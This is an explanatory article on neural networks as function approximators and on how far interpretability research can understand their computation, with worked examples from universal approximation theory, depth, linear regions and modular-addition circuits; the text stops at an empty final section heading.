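# Neural networks as function approximators, and how far their internal computation can be understood

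## What a neural network is and what understanding one could mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs fit a body of data. Neural networks classify photographs, translate between languages and produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model has billions of weights. Anyone with the file can read every one, but the engineers who trained the model usually cannot explain why it produced one answer rather than another. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to how these systems are made: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

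### A function with adjustable numbers

A neural network takes an input x and computes an output f(x; θ), where θ is the full set of the network's parameters. The input is always a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The value of θ determines which function of x the network computes.

Most networks compute f in layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers x and returns another list h:

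h = φ(Wx + b)

Here W is a grid of weights, b is a list of further parameters called biases, and φ is a fixed function applied to each number separately. Each entry of h is the output of one neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and its bias, and applies φ to the total. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neurons' outputs, called activations, become the input to the next layer. Without φ, any stack of layers would reduce to a single round of multiplying and adding. The kink in ReLU lets a network represent functions that are not straight lines. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with enough neurons can closely approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs.

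Two neurons are enough for the absolute value. Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018), in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, write it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The first neuron has weight 1, the second has weight −1, all biases are zero, and the output layer adds the two activations. For x = −3, the first neuron returns ReLU(−3) = 0 and the second returns ReLU(3) = 3, so the output is 3. For x = 2, the activations are 2 and 0, so the output is 2. Doubling both first-layer weights and halving both output weights would leave every output unchanged, so even in a network this small, a single weight means little by itself.

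### How training sets the parameters

Nobody types in the weights of a large network. Training starts from random values and a loss L(θ), a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how much the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

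θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose the two-neuron network is correct except that the output weight on its first neuron is 0.5 instead of 1. On the input 2 it returns 1, where the target is 2, and the squared error is 1. The derivative of that error with respect to the faulty weight is −4. With η = 0.1, and looking at that weight alone, one step raises it to 0.9, the output to 1.8, and cuts the error to 0.04. Training a language model repeats this operation on billions of parameters at once, over a vast quantity of text.

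Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients of a neural network as the architecture (the arrangement of layers), the data, the objective and the learning rule. All of these are explicit, but none describes the computation that the trained network will carry out. For example, Lu and colleagues trained networks of ten layers, with two neurons in each, to compute |x|. Such a network can represent the function exactly, since later layers need only pass the two activations along. But in about 90% of runs, the trained network gave the same output for every input, the average value of |x| over the training range. Typically the inner layers together had come to output zero on every input, which left no gradient for training to follow. These networks were unusually narrow, and a technique called batch normalisation can prevent the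 collapse, so the result doesn't show that networks in general fail this way. It does show that someone can know the target, the architecture and the training rule in full and still have to examine the trained network to learn what it computes.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative AI with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, whereas generative AI systems are, in a phrase he borrows from the researcher Chris Olah, "grown more than they are built". The philosophical paper *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) argues that because developers have limited influence over machine learning systems, these systems can find subtle solutions that programmers would probably have missed, but are also characteristically opaque.

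### Transformers

Language models today are mostly transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. That list begins the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds its output. The layers come in blocks, and each block makes two additions. With h for the residual streams of all the tokens, and leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write them as

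h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes weights over the tokens it can draw on (in a chatbot, that token and the ones before it) and uses them to add a weighted mixture of those tokens' information to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each token separately. It has the same form as the two-neuron network above, W₂φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, but with thousands of hidden units, which researchers call the transformer's neurons. After the last block, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

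Every layer adds to the stream, so the stream's final value is the starting list plus the sum of the layers' contributions, and a researcher can ask how much any one layer supplied. But each layer computes its contribution from a stream that already includes the earlier ones, so removing one contribution generally changes the later ones.

### Hidden, or visible and not understood

People call a system a black box for different reasons. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes a function that is proprietary from one that is too complicated for any human to comprehend. Publishing a model's weights makes them public but doesn't make the model less complicated. Barez and colleagues also use the term for the method of behavioural studies, which compare a model's inputs with its outputs and ignore its internals, whether or not anyone could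 inspect them. Interpretability is concerned with the complicated system, where people can see every part and still not understand how it produces its outputs.

An experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in a neural network, which is far more than a neuroscientist can record from a brain. Simon and colleagues conclude that complexity, not opacity, is the obstacle to a theory. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski was studying AlexNet, an image classifier with over 60 million weights, when Aaron Bornstein interviewed him for the 2016 Nautilus article *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* To claim some understanding of the network, Yosinski said, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers." Reading them aloud at one a second would take nearly two years. His standard may be too strict, since engineers understand a bridge without accounting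 for each atom in it. But engineers can rely on a coarser description of the bridge, in terms of loads and beams, that is known to work. Someone has to find the equivalent for a trained network.

Other kinds of models have this problem too. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that "interpretable" covers several distinct properties, and that a model can have one of them and lack another. He was challenging the common claim that deep networks are not interpretable but linear models are, since a linear model only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

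Simulatability, the strictest, requires that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A linear model with ten inputs passes easily, but with a million inputs, a single prediction would take eleven and a half days at one multiplication a second without stopping. "Reasonable" is a matter of judgement, but Lipton points out that the limits of human cognition leave room for only a few orders of magnitude of disagreement, so a big enough linear model fails on any reading, while a compact neural network might pass. A decision tree reaches an answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, so it can be very large and still have predictions that are easy to follow. A tree twenty questions deep can have over a million endpoints, yet any one prediction takes at most twenty steps.

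Lipton uses "decomposability" to mean that each part of a model (each input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive explanation. The weights of a linear model can be read as strengths of association between each input and the outcome, but what a weight means depends on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example of a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also receives signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Linear models also tend to need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, and if an input can't be interpreted, its weight is no easier to understand.

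Linear models have a clear advantage in algorithmic transparency, which means understanding the training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution. For deep networks, Lipton wrote, nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem. Simon and colleagues argue that this is changing, and point to simplified networks whose training is exactly solvable and to simple laws that govern overall performance. But the theory they foresee deals mainly with coarse statistics, so it might predict how a model's error falls during training without explaining how that model arrived at a particular sentence. Similarly, a full theory of how the million-input linear model is trained still leaves a million weights to interpret.

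### Four grades of understanding

Since "understanding" is as elastic a word as "interpretable", it helps to separate four grades of it, and the two-neuron network can illustrate each.

The least demanding kind of understanding is being able to predict a network's behaviour. Someone who feeds the network 2, −3 and 0.5 and gets back 2, 3 and 0.5 will guess that it returns the absolute value, without examining its internals. Tests of large models also rely on a finite sample of inputs, and they can mislead when conditions change. Nautilus describes a project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications. Neural networks were the most accurate method. A less accurate system of readable rules, trained on the same records, rated patients with asthma as low risk, and the networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. Those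 patients had done well because the hospital sent them to intensive care, so using a model to send them home would have put them in danger. The networks' accuracy on past patients did not reveal this problem. Barez and colleagues add that, more generally, behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot establish that it lacks one.

A second grade of understanding is explaining one output. On the input −3, the first neuron contributes nothing and the second contributes 3, which accounts for the answer. For an image classifier, researchers often compute a saliency map, which marks the pixels that would most change the output if altered. Lipton warns that such a map holds only locally, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different one. An explanation in words, generated by a separate model, can be plausible without matching the computation. The later magazine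 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* criticizes the literature on such explanations for having "dodged the issue of correctness".

A description of the mechanism behind one behaviour must cover a whole class of inputs. In the small network, for example, the second neuron handles negative numbers by flipping their sign, while the first stays at zero. In a transformer, the description is usually a circuit, a subset of components and connections thought to carry out the behaviour. Researchers check the circuit against a set of prompts that call for that behaviour, but a circuit that passes can still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues note that researchers may correctly find that an MLP layer retrieves facts about Paris, yet miss other routes by which the same facts reach the output. Most current work reaches this level of understanding at best. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box*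 (2025) describes reverse-engineering a network as the field's main objective, and finds that most research addresses only fragments of that goal.

Complete understanding requires an account of the whole computation that is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes on every input, and that lets someone predict the output without running the network. For the two-neuron network, one sentence is enough: the sum is x + 0 when x is zero or more and 0 + (−x) when x is negative, so the output is always |x|. A copy of the weights is faithful but would not qualify, because the only way to predict the output from it is to run the network.

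*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work but concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding. According to one reply to the essay, being certain of the answer to even a single question about a network requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in it overturns that answer. If so, certainty about one mechanism requires something close to an account of the whole network. The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have argued that such an account may be too long for anyone to use.

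Even tiny networks can be hard to understand fully. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a set of small networks trained to perform simple algorithmic tasks, as test cases for full understanding. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

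## How networks approximate functions, and what the theorem leaves open

The two-neuron network matches |x| exactly, but most target functions can't be matched exactly. With one input, the graph of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces, so no number of neurons will reproduce a curve such as x². Approximation theory studies how close a network can come and how many neurons that takes. Its best-known result, the universal approximation theorem, explains neither why neural networks succeed nor why they are hard to understand.

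### The theorem and its conditions

A network with one hidden layer of N neurons and a single output computes a sum:

G(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nφ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here w_j and b_j are the incoming weights and the bias of neuron j, a_j is its output weight, and φ is the activation function. In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) assumed that φ is continuous and sigmoidal, meaning that it tends to 0 for large negative inputs and to 1 for large positive ones. He proved that for any continuous function f whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε > 0, some finite N and some choice of weights and biases give |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every such input. The theorem sets no upper limit on the number of neurons or the size of the weights.

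Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, extended the result to every activation function that is continuous, bounded and not constant, and concluded that the power comes from the architecture and not from a particular φ. ReLU is unbounded, so it meets neither set of conditions. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, covered ReLU by proving that, under mild technical conditions, these networks are universal if and only if φ is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding neurons does not raise the maximum degree. If φ has degree 3, a sum of any number of neurons is a polynomial of degree at most 3. Networks can also lose universality without biases. With φ(z) = sin(z) and no biases, G(−x) always equals −G(x), so no such network can approximate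 cos(x) on an interval around zero.

Cybenko's proof is by contradiction and doesn't construct a network. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) gives a construction for one input that shows the idea better. Each neuron is a switch that outputs 0 below its threshold and 1 at or above it. The thresholds divide the interval from 0 to 1 into m equal parts, with one threshold at the start of each part. The first neuron's output weight is f(0), and each later neuron's weight is the change in f since the previous threshold. The sum is a staircase that equals f at every threshold and differs from it by at most C/m in between, where C is the steepest slope of f. C/ε neurons are therefore enough to keep the error within ε. For x², whose slope never exceeds 2 on this interval, 200 neurons are enough for an error of 0.01.

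With d inputs, a similar construction divides the space into small cells of side δ and needs on the order of (1/δ)^d neurons. Ten cells to a side gives 100 cells for two inputs and 10⁷⁸⁴ for a small image of 784 pixels. Cybenko suspected that the great majority of approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms". Some functions need far fewer. Mukherjee and Talukdar recount a 1993 result by Andrew Barron that, for functions without too much fine oscillation, the mean squared error falls at least as fast as 1/m as the number of neurons m grows. This rate holds for any number of inputs, though the constant multiplying 1/m can be large.

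### What depth buys

Straight pieces follow a curve better than steps do. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into 32 equal parts and join the points of x² at their ends with straight lines. Over a part of width h, the line rises above the curve by at most h²/4, so the largest error is (1/32)²/4 = 1/4096. A network with one hidden layer can compute the joined lines as

(1/32)·ReLU(x) + (1/16)·[ReLU(x − 1/32) + ReLU(x − 2/32) + … + ReLU(x − 31/32)]

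The first neuron sets the initial slope of 1/32, and each of the other 31 adds 1/16 to the slope past its own threshold. Each neuron can bend the line only once, so the network needs about one neuron per piece.

Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, obtains the same function by stacking layers. The building block is a tent:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

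Between 0 and 1, the tent rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. It takes two neurons. Feeding its output into a second tent produces two peaks, a third tent makes four, and after s tents the result g_s is a sawtooth with 2^(s−1) peaks. Yarotsky's observation was that doubling the number of straight pieces under x² from 2^(s−1) to 2^s amounts to subtracting g_s(x)/4^s. Five tents therefore give 32 pieces:

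f₅(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − g₃(x)/64 − g₄(x)/256 − g₅(x)/1024

For x = 0.3, the successive tents return 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. The running sum starts at 0.3 and drops to 0.15, 0.1, 0.09375, 0.090625 and finally 0.090234. The true square is 0.09, so the error is 0.000234, just under the limit of 1/4096.

Five tents use ten neurons. If each layer can take input only from the layer before it, four more neurons have to carry the running sum forward, for a total of 14, compared with 32 in a network with one hidden layer. For an error below one in a million, the curve needs 512 pieces, which takes 26 neurons in the deep network and about 512 with one hidden layer. Yarotsky proved more generally that for any smooth function with some curvature, a fixed-depth ReLU network must grow in size at least as a power of 1/ε. With one hidden layer, cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes about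 ten times as many neurons, whereas the deep network for x² needs only a few more layers.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, used sawtooth functions to prove a larger gap between deep and shallow networks. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons can match to within an average error of 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has about 24,000 neurons, and a 20-layer network with a million neurons could not match it to that accuracy. The proof compares how many times the networks' outputs can oscillate. Neurons side by side add their bends together, while layers in sequence can multiply them, so Telgarsky's bound on the number of oscillations has the number of neurons as its base and the number of layers as its exponent. Similarly, adding two polynomials of degree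 10 gives degree 10 at most, but feeding one into the other gives degree 100.

The theorem establishes this advantage for some explicit functions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). It doesn't show that recognising faces or continuing a sentence is one of them. Mukherjee and Talukdar suggest that vision, language and speech have a hierarchical structure that deep networks mirror. This intuition is plausible but unproven.

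Depth also makes a single neuron harder to read. In the shallow network for x², the neuron ReLU(x − 7/32) only steepens the line after 7/32. In the deep network, the second neuron of the fifth layer computes ReLU(g₄(x) − 1/2), which is active on eight separate intervals whose sixteen endpoints are the odd multiples of 1/32. Explaining what this neuron does requires first describing the four tents before it, and a change to one first-layer weight can move all sixteen endpoints. Yet the deep network as a whole has the shorter description: fold the interval in half five times, and after each fold subtract a fraction of the result, with each fraction a quarter of the one before. Someone who sees that pattern understands all 14 neurons. But a person designed this network, and training need not produce anything so regular.

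### Linear regions

As long as an input changes without switching any neuron on or off, a ReLU network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input. A linear region is a set of inputs over which the network computes the same linear function. Both networks for x² have 32 linear regions between 0 and 1. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron divides the plane along a straight line. Later neurons divide it along lines that can bend where they cross the boundaries of earlier neurons. Together, these lines divide the plane into polygons.

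A network of n neurons can produce at most 2^n regions, the number it would produce if every neuron could be on or off independently of the rest. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) presents Guido Montúfar's proof that, with suitable weights, each extra layer multiplies the number of regions, so the maximum grows exponentially with depth. This might suggest that trained deep networks divide their inputs into a vast number of regions.

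In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Boris Hanin and David Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted the linear regions along straight lines through the space of possible images. They found about one region per neuron before training, and the number stayed close to that throughout, in networks that eventually classified 95 to 98% of new digits correctly. They also proved that, for randomly chosen weights, the average count along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. When they added a little random noise to the weights of a sawtooth network, most of its structure disappeared. An exponential number of regions requires finely coordinated weights, which neither random initialization nor gradient descent is likely to produce.

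Their second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), extended the analysis from lines to planes. For a network of 96 neurons in three layers, their formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions on a plane, while the number of possible on-off patterns is 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. When they trained such networks to memorise random labels for random points, a task on which more regions should help, the number of regions rose by only a small factor. Even these counts may exaggerate the complexity, because in an analysis of trained networks cited in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), many regions had nearly the same linear function as others nearby.

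We still can't understand even a small image classifier by listing its regions. The counts along lines and planes cover only thin slices of a 784-dimensional input space. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound on the number of regions is 2^n, the same as the maximum. But the counts make a shorter description more plausible, because the functions that networks learn appear to be much simpler than the most complicated ones they could express.

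### Training, new inputs and the inside of the network

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but training may not find them. Most of the ten-layer networks that Lu and colleagues trained on |x| did not reach them. For some targets, theorists can now prove that training succeeds. The 2026 paper *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* shows that a deep network trained layer by layer can efficiently learn a class of hierarchical functions, some of which no constant-depth network with moderate weights can approximate. The proof covers only that class and a simplified training method.

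AI sceptics have also noticed this gap. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) accepts that capacity is not what limits networks, but objects that the theorem does not show that the right function for a complex system can be learned, or even specified. This is correct about the theorem, but it is weak evidence about what networks can do, because they have learned to write fluent English, a function nobody could have specified in advance.

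The theorem also applies only to a bounded range of inputs. Between 0 and 1, the shallow and deep networks for x² compute exactly the same function. But at x = 2, where x² is 4, the shallow network returns about 2.97, because its last straight piece continues at the same slope, and the deep one returns 2.5. Real training data constrain a network even less, because they specify the target only at scattered points.

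The function also doesn't determine how a network computes it. The shallow network uses 32 thresholds and the deep one uses five folds, so they would need different explanations. Even a single mechanism corresponds to many sets of weights. Reordering the neurons in a network with one hidden layer doesn't change its function, because the output is a sum over those neurons. Ten hidden neurons can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and if no two are identical, each order is a different setting of the weights. The doubling and halving in the two-neuron network also generalizes. Multiplying any ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, leaves the function unchanged.

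Two training runs could therefore end with weights that look unrelated but compute the same thing in the same way, so comparing the weights one by one could be very misleading. These symmetries don't make networks much harder to understand, though, because relabeling and rescaling the neurons turns an explanation of one arrangement into an explanation of the others.

### Universal approximator, therefore black box?

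The ability of neural networks to approximate functions does not by itself imply that they must be black boxes. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) describes them as able to approximate arbitrary continuous functions "but with limited interpretability", although it does not derive the second property from the first.

Being a universal approximator does not make a network a black box, because polynomials are universal approximators too, and a polynomial such as x² + 3x − 1 is easy to understand. Karl Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval as closely as desired, a theorem that Leshno and colleagues use in their own proof. Cybenko points out that his sums of neurons generalise finite Fourier series. Those series are also universal approximators, and engineers routinely read them as lists of frequencies.

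A family of functions is universal if it contains a close match for every target. Universality does not determine whether a particular member is intelligible, so the argument's step from the family to its members is invalid. The two-neuron network for |x| belongs to a universal family and is completely understood, while nobody could work through a linear model with a million inputs, even though linear models are not a universal family.

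A polynomial able to classify photographs would probably be as opaque as a neural network, so a defender might call x² + 3x − 1 an unfair example. A general cubic polynomial in 784 pixels has about 81 million coefficients. Its opacity comes from the number of coefficients, not from universality.

Calling a network a black box requires premises beyond the theorem. The first is that the network is too large for a person to follow its calculations. Size alone is not enough, since an operating system is also enormous, but its programmers divided it into named and documented parts. The second premise is that training left no such plan behind. The third is that nobody has found a shorter description that is faithful to the computation. Together, these premises make the network a black box in the relevant sense, but the third depends on the state of research and could stop being true. *Black Boxes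 in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites Jenna Burrell's well-known list of the sources of opacity, which consists of scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and secrecy, and does not include the power to approximate any function.

Because of universality, knowing that a system is a neural network rules out almost nothing about the function it computes, so people have to study the particular network to find out. If they knew only that a model was linear, they would already know that raising one input by a fixed amount, with the others unchanged, always changes the output by the same amount.

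### Do networks merely interpolate?

Some people doubt that there is much to find inside a network. They think it only interpolates, meaning that it fits a curve through or near its training examples and fills in the gaps to answer new questions. The networks for x² do this, since their output between two neighbouring grid points is a weighted average of the values at those points. If a language model works the same way on a larger scale, the best explanation of an answer is a list of similar training examples, and interpretability researchers are looking for algorithms that don't exist.

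Networks can memorise. Hanin and Rolnick assigned random labels to random points, so a network could get the labels right only by memorising the examples. But a network that memorises data with no pattern may still learn a pattern when there is one. According to Simon and colleagues, it became clear as deep learning developed that networks were "not merely fitting data" but learning structured internal representations. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, attributes this partly to implicit regularisation, a tendency of training to favour simple solutions even when simplicity is not an explicit goal, and describes many networks that learned simple representations of physical systems.

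Even where the interpolation view is true, it is also incomplete. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so saying that a network interpolates doesn't specify which curve it has learned or how it computes the values in between. On some tasks, blending the answers to nearby examples is also of little help. In modular addition, numbers wrap round as on a clock face, so sums on either side of the wrap have answers at opposite ends of the range. Small transformers trained on part of the table of such sums have nevertheless learned to complete the rest, and researchers who analysed their internal computation found a general algorithm built from sines and cosines.

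## A small network understood completely

Modular addition is the best-understood case of a transformer learning an algorithm. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and worked out from the weights how the networks produce their answers. Other researchers have since filled one gap in that account and disputed one of its steps.

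### From memorising to generalising

The network takes three tokens as input (a, b and an equals sign) and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. Its answer is the one with the highest logit. The network has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons, for a total of more than 220,000 parameters. But there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on a random 30% of them and kept the rest for testing.

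After about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised the training questions but still did badly on questions it hadn't seen. At around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The network developed its general algorithm gradually, long before test accuracy jumped. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which algorithm the finished network used, they could measure how much the network relied on it at each stage of training. From pass 1,400 onward, deleting the algorithm's components from the scores did increasing damage. Test accuracy jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers faded. The likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. The general algorithm needs smaller weights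 than the memorised table does. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never generalised.

### Adding on a circle

The numbers 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock, 3.19 degrees apart. The number 60 is then at 191.2 degrees and 70 is at 223.0. Their angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 54.2, the position of 17. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the position of the remainder when their sum is divided by 113.

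The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. Write w = 2πk/113, where the frequency k is the number of hours between consecutive numbers on the clock face. The embedding, each token's starting list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP layers combine them:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

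The output weights then give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

A single circle would work in principle, but small errors elsewhere in the network could easily change the answer. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, a margin of only 0.0015. With k = 14, the neighbours score much lower, but an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.9985, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn of 113.

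The network avoids this problem by adding the scores from several circles. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives the scores these frequencies would produce with equal weights, though the network's actual weights differ somewhat.

| Answer is wrong by | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
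| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Of all the wrong answers, those that are off by 16 come closest, and they still trail by 2.41.

### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

The first clue came from Fourier analysis of the weights. This method rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. A list of 113 numbers can contain 56 different frequencies, and an arbitrary list would contain some of each. The network's embedding contained only six at more than negligible strength, and later layers used five of them. Those five accounted for almost everything in the weights connecting the neurons to the scores.

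The formula also reproduced the network's output. Across all questions and candidate answers, the network produces 113³ scores, or about 1.4 million. A sum of the five cosines, each with one fitted weight, explained 95% of the variance in these scores.

Such patterns could be present without affecting the network's output, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss on test questions from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Most of what the formula leaves out therefore seems to be noise that slightly worsens the network's predictions. Four more training runs produced the same algorithm, each with its own set of three or four frequencies.

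The account was still incomplete. A simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well, but not the other 79. Nanda and colleagues also described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs without explaining how its neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

The analysis also did not explain why training should produce waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a competition among frequencies within each neuron of a two-layer network, in which the neuron's random starting weights determine the winner. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that theoretical work on this competition presupposes the waves, because it begins by breaking the weights down into them. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

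### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that a small change in architecture can produce a different algorithm. They trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and varied how far attention could depend on the input. In networks with ordinary attention they found the algorithm described above, which they named the clock. It has to multiply a's coordinates by b's, and attention can do that. When attention is constant, it can only average the two points:

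½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The average lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of the line depends only on a + b. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 average to a point in the direction of 2 o'clock. So do 12 and 4, which have the same sum on the clock. The pair 6 and 10 also has that sum, and its average lies on the same line but on the opposite side, towards 8 o'clock. Each possible sum therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name pizza. The MLP layer works out which pair of slices the point is in, and the score becomes

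|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is a weakness. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, although their sums differ. More circles help, because numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy, three gave 91.4% and six gave 100%. The clock network needed only three circles for 100%.

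Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither algorithm. Only 34% of their one-layer networks passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and nobody has explained those networks in the same detail.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained the missing MLP step for pizza networks. Each neuron receives a wave with its own offset φ and sends the outputs a wave with offset 2φ, and the offsets are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area, with φ running from −π to π, is

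∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c))

Together, the neurons approximate the cosine on the right, though no single neuron computes it. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the total area of the rectangles differed from the true area by 3 to 5%. In 100 of their 151 networks, every neuron followed the pattern, with its main input frequency matching its main output frequency.

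They also noticed that the clock formula fitted the scores of this supposed pizza network better than the pizza formula did, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The neurons carry a weaker second wave at double the main frequency, which compensates for the pizza method's weakness on opposite pairs. A network that averages its inputs can therefore produce scores like a clock network's.

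McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, see clock and pizza as two implementations of one algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The number 113 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to use in this way, but each frequency narrows the possible answers approximately. The frequency k = 14, for instance, gives high scores to the right answer and to answers 8 and 16 away from it. Only the right answer scores high at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, and the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

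Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally. They looked at all the neurons of one frequency together in one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks, and found that the inputs to those neurons formed the same disc as in a pizza network. They then found strong similarities between the two architectures across hundreds of trained networks.

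This challenge concerns whether attention multiplies the coordinates before the neurons receive them. It does not affect the scoring formula, which comes later. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, an explanation can predict the output and pass ablation tests but still describe an intermediate step wrongly. Whether clock and pizza count as one algorithm or two also depends on how much detail the description includes, a problem that mechanistic explanations face in general.

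### Turning an explanation into a proof

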